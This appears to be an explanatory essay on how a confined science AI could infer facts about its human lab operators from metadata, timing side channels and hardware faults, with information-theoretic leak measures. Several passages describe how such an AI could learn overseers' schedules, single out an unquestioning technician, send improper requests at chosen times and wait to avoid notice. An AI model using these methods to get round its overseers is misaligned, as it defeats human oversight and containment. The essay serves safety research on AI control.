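# What a restricted science AI could infer about its human operators from laboratory metadata and side channels

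## Why a science AI might be kept ignorant of people, and what its laboratory sends back

A restricted science AI is one that its developers train and use only on scientific or technical problems, while deliberately keeping information about people out of it. Some AI safety researchers favour such systems because an AI that knows nothing about people should find it hard to deceive or manipulate them. Keeping the AI ignorant is harder once the science needs experiments, because people prepare the samples, schedule the instruments and check the readings, and their habits affect what the AI receives. A result can arrive late because the request sat over a weekend, or a reading can shift because somebody opened a new bottle of reagent.

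The AI's operators are the people who prepare, run, schedule or check the experiments it asks for. Some of the traces they leave are laboratory metadata, meaning data about how a result was produced, such as times, instruments, batches and quality flags. Other traces are in the measured values themselves or in the timing of replies.

### STEM AI and the case against human models

Evan Hubinger named the best-known version of this idea "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to check that it is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. If this worked, the system would be very good at science but lack the detailed models of human behaviour that would help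 it trick people.

Hubinger points to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models* for the reasons behind that hope. They use "human model" to mean, roughly, a learned model of how people judge things, such as what they approve of or what looks good to them when they have limited time and information. They distinguish this from what people want on reflection, and most of their worry is about the difference between the two.

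Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented city data and review the design before deciding whether to trust it with the real city. If the AI has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good to the reviewers is probably good. If it has such a model, it may have optimised the design partly to look good, and the reviewers cannot tell, since their own judgement is the only test they have. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this problem using mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the judgement of the people auditing them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare the AI to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

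They concede that keeping the AI ignorant of people does not remove the problem. Developers who reject a bad design and then debug the system select, over many versions, for designs that get past them. This selection is weaker, though, because it happens between versions rather than within the AI's own search.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if an AI ends up doing something its developers would disapprove of, such as breaking into a secure system or hiding its activity, a good psychological model of the staff would help it predict their mistakes and oversights. A bug, such as an objective with its sign flipped, also seems less dangerous to them in a system whose objective concerns abstract puzzles than in one whose objective concerns human preferences. One of their more speculative concerns is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering. The audit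 argument looks the strongest of these because it holds even for an AI with no bad intentions.

Proponents of keeping an AI ignorant of people raise many of the substantial objections themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant grant that it is hard to specify a useful task completely without drawing on human preferences, since explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. Hubinger notes that a STEM AI could not help align later AI systems with human aims, because its own safety comes from not thinking about humans. It could therefore speed up dangerous technology without making that technology safer. He also notes that a model that considers only things inside its sandbox might still build another model that considers things outside it. Keeping an AI ignorant of people also limits oversight. When people correct an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, they reveal a good deal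 about themselves, so the AI has to learn mostly from results instead, and its reasoning may be harder to follow.

The AI's ignorance of people also can't be complete. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even a task that seems unrelated to people reveals something about the human purposes behind it. A transit system, for example, is for human passengers, and a puzzle contains information about whoever designed it, especially if the designer tuned it to encode a more human-centred problem.

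Besides the leak through the questions the AI is given, a laboratory adds another through the results it sends back. In Hubinger's sketch the AI works on abstract problems, but the benefits he hopes for, such as nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses, would at some point require someone to run experiments. Kumar and Garrabrant advise modeling humans either very well or not at all, and an AI that pieced together a partial picture of its operators, which nobody had intended or checked, would fall between the two.

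### Side channels and covert channels

Leaks of this kind occur through what computer security calls a side channel, an unintended route that reveals information through how a process runs, such as its timing, and not through its official output. The classic demonstration is Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, which showed that response times can reveal an entire secret key.

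Many cryptographic systems compute *y* to the power *x*, modulo *n*, where *x* is the secret key and an eavesdropper can find out *y* and *n*. A simple program works through the binary digits of *x* one at a time and performs an extra multiplication only when the digit is 1. How long that multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. An attacker who already has the earlier digits can calculate those numbers and estimate the time the extra multiplication would need for each *y*. The attacker then guesses the next digit, subtracts the predicted time from every measured total, and looks at the spread of the remainders, which shrinks if the guess is right and grows if it is wrong. In Kocher's test on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, with 250 timings per comparison, the right guess left the smaller spread in 2,168 of 2,450 trials. The attacker can notice a mistake and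 go back, because after a wrong digit none of the later ones correlate with the timings.

Timing variations that are useless one by one add up when the observer knows the inputs and can collect many replies, as an AI that writes its own requests can. Kocher remarks that intuition would have suggested a much smaller leak, perhaps just the number of 1s in the key. But the attack also relied on knowledge of how the target works, which a restricted science AI lacks. Kocher thought an attacker could probably infer the design from timings as well, but that would likely be harder with a technician, who is much more complex than a multiplication routine.

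In a covert channel, by contrast, the sender leaks information on purpose. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program could encode data in the bill for its services. Even if the customer restricts the form of the bill, it might convey a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the machine while an accomplice program measures the changes in the machine's speed.

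Lampson applied "covert channel" to any route not intended for carrying information. Later usage is narrower. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Chothia and colleagues reserve the strict sense for channels whose sender and receiver collude, and use "side channel" when the sender is an unwitting victim. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, likewise defines a *covert timing channel* as one party signalling to another by changing the response times that the other observes. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) instead treats the side channel as a special case of the covert channel. A colluding sender can exploit a given mechanism at least as well as an unwitting one, so the capacity of the covert channel is an upper limit on what the side channel can leak.

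Technicians are not trying to tell the AI anything, so their traces count as side channels. The most a technician could convey by deliberately choosing finishing times is still an upper limit on what those times could reveal about the technician.

In the textbook cases, Lampson and Kocher worried about secrets getting out of a protected computation, whereas here the AI is confined and facts get in. An input side channel carries facts about the outside world into a contained computation. People disagree about whether designers can close all such channels.

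### An AI connected to a real laboratory

AI systems already plan experiments, receive the results and plan the next ones. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a Boston laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots run experiments that customers specify in software. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, each in four copies, plus controls. Software checked that the robots could physically carry out each design, the robots mixed, incubated and measured the samples, and the data went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds, the cost per gram of protein was 40% below the best earlier figure. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates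 over six months, while OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives 580.

Smith and colleagues report that the people involved in the experiments mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables. OpenAI adds that improvements to the protocol also needed human oversight.

At first, the laboratory sent GPT-5 protein yields. From the fourth round on, the researchers also sent reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors, instrument settings and actual incubation times, which could differ from the intended 20 hours when the laboratory was busy. They added this information because it might help the science. Results improved sharply in that round, but GPT-5 also gained internet access, data-analysis tools and a key paper at the same time, and the staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the metadata's contribution is unknown.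 Still, the episode shows how scientific needs can work against secrecy. Any competent scientist would want to know the incubation time because it is a chemical variable, but it also indicates how busy the laboratory was.

The effects of human work were visible even in the yields alone. In early notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the scatter between identical copies on a plate, which had a standard deviation above 40% of the mean. Staff then changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical scatter fell to 17%. GPT-5 had learned from human text and already had the concept of a technician. A restricted science AI would lack that explanation and would see only that the noise fell after it recorded a complaint.

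### One request, step by step

The traces are easier to follow in a simplified, imaginary laboratory with eight technicians, four on a day shift and four on an evening shift. A restricted science AI sends the laboratory 40 requests each weekday, or five per technician if they share the work evenly. Each result includes the measured values, a completion time, and a quality flag that marks it as sound or suspect. The AI receives no names, comments or instrument logs.

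Suppose the AI requests the yield of an enzyme reaction at a certain temperature. The laboratory may accept or refuse the request, and even a refusal is informative. In the GPT-5 project, most of the enzymes the model suggested were never available to it because the researchers could not buy them. A restricted science AI would see only that some substances are available and others are not, for reasons that have nothing to do with chemistry.

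An accepted request waits in a queue until a person or an instrument is free. This wait, the queue delay, is part of the turnaround time, which runs from the request to the return of the result. The queue delay depends on how many people are at work, the time of day, and what other work the laboratory considers more urgent.

Then a technician thaws the enzyme, pipettes it and labels the tube. One technician may consistently dispense a little more than another, and any flaw in a bottle of reagent affects every sample prepared from it. Such variation produces batch effects, which are systematic differences between groups of measurements caused by how, when or by whom the samples were processed. Now and then somebody swaps two tubes, and the AI receives accurate measurements attributed to the wrong samples. The readings also depend on the state of the instrument, so they drift over time and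 then jump when someone recalibrates it.

Next, a technician checks the quality of the reading and passes it, flags it or repeats the run. A flag reflects that person's sense of what a sound result looks like, and a repeat lengthens the turnaround time. Finally, the result goes back with its completion time. These times follow the work closely if the staff upload each result as they finish it, but if they upload everything before going home, the results arrive in clumps that mark the ends of shifts. Robots can take over some of these steps, which removes some of the traces that people leave.

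### What an AI might infer, from weak to strong

The facts behind these traces differ a great deal in how much evidence they need and in how much harm they could do. Roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. That operators exist. Results stop every night and for two days in every seven, and no enzyme keeps a seven-day week. An AI with no idea of people might still put the rhythm down to a machine.
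2. How many there are. The number of results per hour has a ceiling, but four technicians on shift and four instruments could produce much the same one.
3. When they work. Completion times can separate the day shift from the evening shift, and over a year they can pick out holidays.
4. Who did what. If technicians differ consistently in their measurements, the AI might sort the results into eight groups. It would have a label for each person and no name.
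5. What the organization wants. Some kinds of request come back sooner than others of equal difficulty, and some never get accepted.
6. What the operators believe. This means their expectations about the science, and perhaps about the AI.

Knowing how many people work in the laboratory would hardly help an AI fool anyone. Knowing their working hours would help more, since they indicate when nobody is watching. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits begins to apply near the top of the list, and an AI could get that far by studying quality flags. Suppose a technician tends to flag readings that contradict the textbook, even when the run was good. The AI can request the same experiment several times and check whether the flags correlate with technical noise or with surprising values. With enough flags, it has data on what its reviewers find plausible, which is the information its designers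 meant to withhold.

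## Whether a sealed AI can learn about the outside at all

In *Side-channels* (2022), the AI safety researcher David A. Dalrymple (davidad) argues that developers could stop an AI built for a particular task from learning any specific facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. Security engineers often treat side channels as inevitable, and Dalrymple agrees that secrets will leak out of a computer, but he doesn't think facts will inevitably get in. If he is right, developers could keep a restricted science AI ignorant of people, at least until they connected it to a laboratory.

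### The argument from determinism

Someone outside a computer can try to learn its secrets by any physical means, such as an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor, but a program inside has only its inputs. Suppose the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and the computer runs it correctly. Then, for a given input, its intermediate steps and output are the same wherever and whenever it runs and whoever is on shift, so they can't reveal any of those things. At most, the program could learn that whoever runs it has enough computing power to do so. davidad doubts even that, since the machine might have found a shortcut.

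Any other fact about the outside has to come in through the input, which davidad's first condition restricts. Under this condition, developers should provide only training inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early theory that physicists have since replaced. The requirement about octopuses excludes clues about human psychology, and the one about atoms excludes clues about real chemistry, and therefore about viruses. An observation shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other, so even a very intelligent AI can't learn whether humans or octopuses built it from an input that both would have supplied with equal probability.

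The second condition is that the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the program runs, should have no clock, network connection or source of randomness, and that its memory should correct errors. Each of the forbidden items would be an extra input that could vary with the outside world.

His best example of the first condition is self-play in the board game Go, where a program starts from the rules and learns by playing against itself. He suspects this is why people tend to feel safe about even an arbitrarily strong version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player. Another example is a simulator of Newtonian physics containing fairly rigid objects of random shapes. The simulator would be more useful to engineers than Go, but potentially riskier. Even Go contains a tiny clue about the outside, because people chose the 19-by-19 board.

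davidad doesn't expect AI companies to meet either condition by default, and he notes that CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages used for training, was not assembled with this kind of care. His argument also covers only what the AI learns. Its answers still reach people, and he warns that their effects on human minds could be hard to notice.

### Rounding errors, hardware faults and improvised clocks

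Commenters on the post looked for facts that might reach a sealed AI anyway, starting with how computers store numbers. Computers keep most fractions to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three-digit precision, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. If a computer splits a long sum among eight processor cores, the rounding errors therefore reveal how the sum was split. Other design choices, such as whether to allow a negative zero, each reveal a few more bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. One commenter wondered whether an AI could collect enough bits to guess its computer's design and break into it.

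davidad replied that most such choices are natural ones, which other minds would probably make too. He guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would have "subnormals", a special format for numbers very close to zero. In that case, finding subnormals could be at most ten times likelier on a human computer than on an alien one, which makes them worth at most about 3.3 bits of evidence. He would filter out certain error codes that differ between manufacturers. The commenter answered that the bits add up and that nobody knows how many the AI needs. That is a reasonable worry about break-ins, but these bits describe a processor and say almost nothing about the people who use it.

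Hardware faults are a more basic problem because they break the assumption that the computer runs the program correctly. A cosmic ray, for example, can flip a bit in memory. davidad cited a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. Together, these figures give between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults in the whole training run. He concluded that an AI would probably get zero bits of information this way.

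But the two kinds of "device" are different. His upper figure probably comes from Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues' *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (2015), which found that a common type of error correction may miss up to 20 errors per billion hours in each memory chip. One supercomputer in the study had 1,144,832 memory chips in 8,944 nodes, or 128 per node. If every device in the GPT-3 estimate relied on 128 chips, the expected number of faults would rise to between 0.03 and 8. This correction is rough because AI processors use different memory, but it is large enough that the estimate no longer supports "probably zero".

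Memory may not be the main source of errors. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and found their memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of their hardware. Many of the errors they counted crashed the program, so they were easy to notice. Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong answer without any warning, is worse for davidad's argument. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), citing experience at Meta, gives an expected rate of one such event every one to two weeks in large training runs. Detection is still incomplete. The method in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of the faults injected into one small language model and 63% in another. Once a fault is detected, recomputing the suspect training step can limit the damage,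 as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) showed on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

A long training run today therefore probably contains some errors. davidad's second reply was that a few stray bits would be about as random as bits can be, and that no algorithm could turn them into useful facts about life on Earth. This holds up better, even though the errors aren't completely random. One vendor's memory chips failed almost three times as often at 7,300 feet in Los Alamos as near sea level in Oakland, so an AI that could count its own faults might in principle estimate its altitude. It would struggle, because fault rates also depend on who made the chips. Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues report in *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory* that rates on the Los Alamos machine ranged from 18.8 to 73.6 per billion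 hours across three vendors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that silent corruption usually comes from hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions. Such corruption could therefore also reveal something about a particular chip, but none of this would let an AI infer a technician's habits.

In *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, the commenter β-redex raised the problem of processor flaws. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. In the Spectre attack, a wrong guess leaves traces that let a program read data it should not see. davidad answered that leaky processors only let secrets out, but β-redex pointed out that the attacker in Spectre is the sandboxed program itself, so the leak is an input side channel. davidad then argued that such attacks need a clock, a timer, or memory that several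 tasks use at once, and that a sandbox can leave all of these out. He compared it to the programs that run on blockchains, which have to be fully deterministic because many computers must agree on the result.

Another comment called this circular. A sandbox in which nothing varies obviously leaks nothing, but its designers have to be sure they have found everything that varies, and a program might improvise a clock from something they overlooked. The commenter's example was Rowhammer, an attack that rewrites one part of memory so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring part. The flips depend on how fast the rewrites come, so a program that inserted another instruction between rewrites might be able to tell how long that instruction took. The commenter claimed only that something like this might work, not that this exact trick would.

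AI training adds a difficulty that ordinary blockchain programs don't have, because it spreads the work over many processors. If the processors add in their results in the order they finish, their speeds affect the rounding, so the results depend on timing. The developers can prevent this by fixing the order, but then some processors sit idle while they wait for others. davidad thinks that large training runs mostly accept this waiting already, and that a company that cared could make the whole process deterministic without noticeably slowing it.

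An improvised clock seems the most worrying of these leaks, because people's schedules determine when things happen. But a sealed AI has little human activity to time unless other people's work slows down its computer.

### Whether the leak can be exactly zero

davidad admits that engineers cannot make hardware perfect, and claims only that a careful developer can make the leak negligible. Others went further. In a follow-up debate later the same month, one supporter argued that after developers remove the clock, the network and the randomness, only random errors remain. The supporter then appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method can learn anything from data where every pattern is equally likely, and concluded that the AI's chance of breaking out was zero.

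A critic replied that even a random error can carry information. Suppose an AI can add and compare numbers but doesn't know how its computer stores them. In binary, one flipped bit can turn an 8 into a 9 or a 12 but not into a 7, so the AI learns something about the storage from the values it sees after a flip. The critic agreed that this is very little information. Still, it means that the claim of exactly zero information holds only for the ideal mathematical function, and is only approximately true of a physical computer. The hardware defects described above also weaken the claim that all the errors are random.

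The objections to the first condition are more serious. One participant, like Kumar and Garrabrant, thought an AI would learn something about people even from abstract problems, because the problems' format and range are clues. In reply, the supporter proposed controlling the data and giving the AI only what it needs. That reduces what the AI can learn about people, but someone still has to choose which problems matter.

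Critics also doubted that many useful tasks would meet the condition. An AI that does pure mathematics needs no facts about the world, but one meant to cure cancer needs a lot of physics, chemistry and mammalian biology. Designing a faster processor takes detailed knowledge of existing factories, tools and software, much of which would be different in the octopuses' universe. One critic thought that only a few extremely narrow parts of such work would qualify. The supporter conceded that this might be a big problem but still wanted to test how much a sealed AI could do.

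For a restricted science AI, the critics are right about the condition as davidad worded it, since an AI that studies real enzymes has to learn how real atoms behave. Its developers could still keep half of the condition by asking whether the data would be just as likely if very different minds had studied the same chemistry in the same universe. A table of melting points would nearly pass this weaker test, but data showing the seven-day rhythm of a human laboratory would fail it.

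### What a live laboratory changes

A laboratory fails even the weaker test, because each result depends partly on the people who produced it. Octopus scientists might measure the same enzyme, but they wouldn't pipette like the technician on the evening shift or flag the same readings as suspect. The laboratory also breaks the second condition, since the AI can use the time between a request and its result as a clock. davidad's argument is still valid, but the laboratory gives the AI much of the information he wanted to keep out.

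How much information reaches the AI depends on how the developers connect it to the experiments. They could train it on a fixed dataset, exchange requests and results with it in rounds and switch it off between them, or run it continuously and send it each result as it comes.

| | Fixed data | Offline rounds | Live loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experiments | None | Between rounds | At any time |
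| Evidence of timing | Only times recorded in the data | Only times recorded in the data | Recorded times, plus the wait itself |
| Human review of what goes in | Once, before training | Before each round | Only by delaying results |

A fixed dataset can still contain traces of humans, and a clever AI might notice that measurements shift from one batch to the next. But it cannot order a new experiment to find out why. Developers can also take as long as they like to clean the dataset, and they can run the training deterministically.

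Offline rounds let the AI test its guesses. If it suspects that some readings depend on who took them, it can request many identical samples and check whether the results cluster. It gets only one such test per round, and people can inspect both the requests and the results before passing them on. The AI can also learn from what the staff do between rounds. If they fix a problem it complained about, as in the GPT-5 protein project, it could learn that complaints get a response. Recorded incubation times, which GPT-5 also received, put clock readings back into the data.

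In a live loop, the AI can keep computing while it waits and count its own steps. Removing completion times from the results doesn't help much, because a request that sits over a weekend comes back after many more steps. If the AI has several requests open at once, it can also see which one comes back first. After each delay, it can immediately send a similar request at a different point in the cycle, or an identical one to see whether the delay repeats. Developers could release results on a fixed schedule, or pause the AI whenever it is waiting, which turns the loop into a series of short rounds.

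Determinism is still useful in a live loop because it lets the developers audit the leak. If they record every input and the exact step at which it arrived, they can rerun the AI and get the same behaviour. Apart from hardware faults and flaws in the sandbox, that record contains everything the AI could have learned about the laboratory while it was running.

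## Counting leaked information in bits

Most of the record of an AI's inputs is about chemistry, but developers also need to know how much of it is about the staff. Security researchers measure leaks in bits. They use a rule, stated in Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), that the initial uncertainty about a secret equals the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. Here, the secret can be any fact about the operators that the developers want to withhold, such as who did a particular job.

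### Entropy and mutual information

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If an unknown *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*p*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible values. In the imaginary laboratory, eight technicians share the work equally, so each of them did a given job with probability 1/8. Since log₂ 8 = 3, the entropy is 3 bits. Three yes-or-no questions, each of which halved the list of candidates, would settle who did the job. An uneven workload lowers the entropy because the answer becomes easier to predict. If one technician did half of all the jobs and the other seven shared the rest, it would be about 2.4 bits.

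Now suppose the completion time shows whether the day shift or the evening shift did the job, and nothing more. Four equally likely candidates are left, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain. Let *Y* be what the AI observes, and let *H*(*X*|*Y*) be the entropy of *X* that remains, on average, after the AI has seen *Y*. The mutual information is

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the completion time gives exactly as much information about the technician's identity as the identity gives about the completion time. Developers can therefore estimate the leak by asking how much better they could predict a completion time if they knew who was doing the work.

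*H*(*X*|*Y*) is an average, so it can hide large differences between people. If six technicians worked by day and two in the evening, completion times would leak about 0.8 bits on average. But a job completed in the evening would narrow the candidates to two people, compared with six for a job completed during the day.

### Average uncertainty and the single guess

An average can also hide a serious risk that someone will guess the secret outright. Smith shows this with two programs that handle a secret number. Suppose the number is 64 binary digits long. The first program prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise, while the second always prints the last nine digits. Measured by mutual information, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9. Yet the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second's output has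 only one chance in 2⁵⁵, or about 36 million billion, of guessing the remaining digits.

Smith therefore proposes a measure based on the chance of guessing correctly in one try. Before the observer sees anything, the best strategy is to name the most likely value, which succeeds with probability

*V*(*X*) = max *p*(*x*).

The min-entropy of *X* is log₂(1/*V*(*X*)). After seeing *Y*, the observer names whichever value is now most likely, and the average chance of success is

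*V*(*X*|*Y*) = Σ max *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*),

where the sum runs over the possible observations *y* and the maximum is over the values *x*. The min-entropy leakage is the increase in this chance, expressed in bits:

log₂(*V*(*X*|*Y*) / *V*(*X*)).

By this measure, the program that sometimes prints the whole secret leaks about 61 bits, and the other still leaks 9. The two measures agree for the laboratory's shifts. Knowing the shift doubles the chance of naming the right technician, from 1/8 to 1/4, so it leaks log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

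The two measures can disagree in a laboratory too. Suppose the staff remove the completion times, but one result in five accidentally includes a code that identifies which of the eight technicians did the work. The average leak is a fifth of 3 bits, or 0.6 bits, which is less than the shift leaked. But the chance of a correct guess is now 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/8) = 0.3, so the min-entropy leakage is about 1.26 bits, which is more than the shift leaked.

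Neither ranking suits every purpose. Smith points out that an attacker who gets several guesses benefits more from a leak that always narrows the options. If a wrong guess would trigger an alert, a leak that occasionally reveals everything may be more dangerous, since the attacker can wait to guess until the answer is certain. An AI that wanted to avoid notice would have reason to wait.

### The most a channel can carry

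Both measures depend on how likely each answer was beforehand. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any set of starting probabilities could produce:

*C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*), over all distributions *p*(*x*).

Smith notes that researchers who study anonymity use capacity when they cannot reasonably assume any particular distribution. Such an assumption is often unreasonable for a laboratory too, because holidays and staff turnover keep changing how much of the work each person does.

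Developers can also calculate an upper limit on leaked information without knowing anything about the staff. The most bits a data field can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it can take. A quality flag that is either "sound" or "suspect" carries at most 1 bit. A completion time recorded to the minute has 1,440 possible values in a day, so it carries at most log₂ 1440, or about 10.5, bits. A laboratory that returned one result a day could therefore leak up to 10.5 bits a day through its timestamps, and one that returned 40 could leak up to 420.

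Most of this capacity has nothing to do with people. A timestamp can reveal at most 3 bits about which of eight technicians did the job, because 3 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The rest mostly reflects when the AI sent the request, how long the reaction takes, whether the instrument was free, and chance, although some of it may reflect other facts about people, such as when they take lunch. Rounding the times to the hour would lower the capacity to about 4.6 bits, but the AI could still tell the day shift from the evening shift.

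### What zero leakage means

A laboratory leaks nothing about its technicians if *I*(*X*;*Y*) = 0, which is true exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent. The AI would then be equally likely to receive the same data whoever did the work. Security researchers call this noninterference. davidad's condition about octopuses is the same requirement, applied to whoever built the AI.

An AI can learn something useful from metadata even when the min-entropy leakage is zero. Suppose one of the four evening technicians carries out any request without questioning it. If the AI doesn't know the shift, its best guess for a given job is that somebody else did it, which is right 7/8 of the time. If it knows the shift, that guess is always right for day jobs and right 3/4 of the time for evening jobs, which still averages 7/8. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero. But the mutual information is about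 0.14 bits, and the AI could double the chance that an improper request reaches the unquestioning technician by sending it in the evening.

*Y* also has to include everything the AI receives, taken together. Suppose a technician measures each sample twice, and each reading is equally likely to be high or low no matter who takes it. If one technician's two readings always agree and another's are unrelated, only the two readings together give information about who took them. Developers who test each field separately would miss this.

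### How small leaks add up

Most traces of individual people are much weaker than the shift. Suppose two technicians are equally likely to have handled a job, and their turnaround times follow bell curves with averages 10 minutes apart and standard deviations of 30 minutes. The AI's best strategy is to guess the faster technician whenever the turnaround time is below the midpoint between the two averages. It would be right about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

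The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives a limit on how much information such a noisy signal can carry. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a post from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, states it as *C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR), where *B* is the range of frequencies available and SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For separate readings, this amounts to ½ log₂(1 + SNR) bits each. Each technician's average lies 5 minutes from the midpoint, so the signal's power is 5² = 25 and the noise's is 30² = 900. The limit is about 0.02 bits per result, and because the signal is so weak, the two technicians' times carry almost that much.

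But if the AI can link many results to the same person, it can average them. The average of *n* independent results has a standard deviation of 30/√*n* minutes. With 200 results, that is about 2.1 minutes, so a 10-minute difference is easy to detect.

| Results known to come from one person | Chance of naming the right technician |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99% |

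There is only 1 bit to learn about which of two people is the operator, so two hundred results at 0.02 bits each cannot add up to 4 bits. Later results increasingly repeat what earlier ones revealed, and the total approaches 1 bit.

The 99% figure depends on two assumptions that could easily fail. First, the AI has to know which results came from the same technician. At five jobs a day, a technician needs eight weeks to produce 200 results, and those results come back mixed with everyone else's. If the AI could link only one day's five results, perhaps because they shared a tray, it would be right about 65% of the time.

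The delays also have to be independent, but a broken instrument or a busy week can slow many results at once. If every pair of delays had a correlation of 0.1, the AI's accuracy after 200 results would fall from 99% to about 70%, and more results would barely help. The AI could regain some accuracy by comparing both technicians' results from the same days, since the shared delays would cancel out.

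*Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) shows that unlimited independent observations reveal the full pattern of responses that a secret produces. The observer can then distinguish any two secrets unless their patterns are identical. If the four technicians on each shift worked in exactly the same way, the AI would always be 2 bits short of identifying one of them, though real people are unlikely to work so alike.

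Backes and Köpf also tested a circuit of the kind that some encryption systems use. They assumed an attacker who could measure its running time but not see its inputs. The first timing revealed almost half of the information about the key. Further timings eventually revealed the rest, but much more slowly.

### When the AI chooses its requests

An AI that writes its own requests can choose those likely to produce informative results. *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) describes such an observer's strategy as a tree. Each branching point is a query, each branch is a possible response, and the observer uses the response to decide what to ask next. The paper measures security by the average uncertainty that remains after the observer follows the best possible strategy with a given number of queries.

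In the paper's small example, the secret is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and three queries are available. One separates 1 from the rest, one separates 4 from the rest, and one separates {1, 2} from {3, 4}. An observer who starts with the third query can then pick whichever of the other two splits the remaining pair, and always find the secret in two queries. If the observer had to choose both queries in advance, the answers would reveal only 1.5 of the 2 bits on average.

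Köpf and Basin also applied the method to simulated arithmetic circuits with inputs of up to eight binary digits. Kocher had said, roughly, that intuition would suggest timing reveals only the number of 1s in the key. In the simulations, a single timing measurement revealed more than that, and a second could reveal everything else.

How quickly a leak grows over repeated queries depends on how well each query divides the possibilities. Smith compares a password checker, which tests whether a guess is exactly right, with a program that reveals whether the secret is larger than the guess. If all values of the secret are equally likely, a single query to either program has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. But ten password guesses can distinguish at most 11 cases, while ten comparisons can distinguish 1,024. Developers who measure the leakage from only one query could therefore badly underestimate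 the leakage from a series.

Suppose a laboratory's shift change happens at one of 16 equally likely quarter-hours, so the AI starts with 4 bits of uncertainty about the time, and suppose readings from the evening shift run slightly higher than those from the day shift. If the AI requests a reading midway through the possible period, the result shows whether the change comes before or after that moment. If each reading clearly showed which shift took it, the AI could find the time of the change with four requests, each halving the remaining possibilities. With noisy readings, it would have to repeat each request.

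An AI that had to plan all its requests in advance could still cover the 15 boundaries between those quarter-hours, which is less than half a day's work for this laboratory. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) proves more generally that a fixed list of queries can reveal as much as any finite adaptive strategy if it repeats every query in that strategy enough times. With unlimited queries, the maximum leak is the same for fixed lists and adaptive strategies.

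The saving can still be very large when there are many possible queries. In one of Boreale and Pampaloni's examples, one of *N* envelopes contains a secret bit and each of the others contains a note naming the right envelope. Someone who reads the notes needs to open at most two envelopes, while someone who ignores them may have to open *N* − 1. A science AI can design an almost unlimited range of experiments, so limiting its ability to adapt them to earlier results could slow the leak considerably, even though the total information leaked would eventually be the same.

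These results come from systems simpler than a laboratory. Köpf and Basin assume that the secret stays constant, as an encryption key does, but the technician can change from one job to the next. Adaptive queries are therefore more likely to reveal stable facts, such as the rota or a technician's habits, than who did one past job. Boreale and Pampaloni also assume that earlier queries don't affect later answers. But people remember odd requests and may behave differently afterwards, which could confuse the AI or give it something new to observe.

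### Estimating a leak from real records

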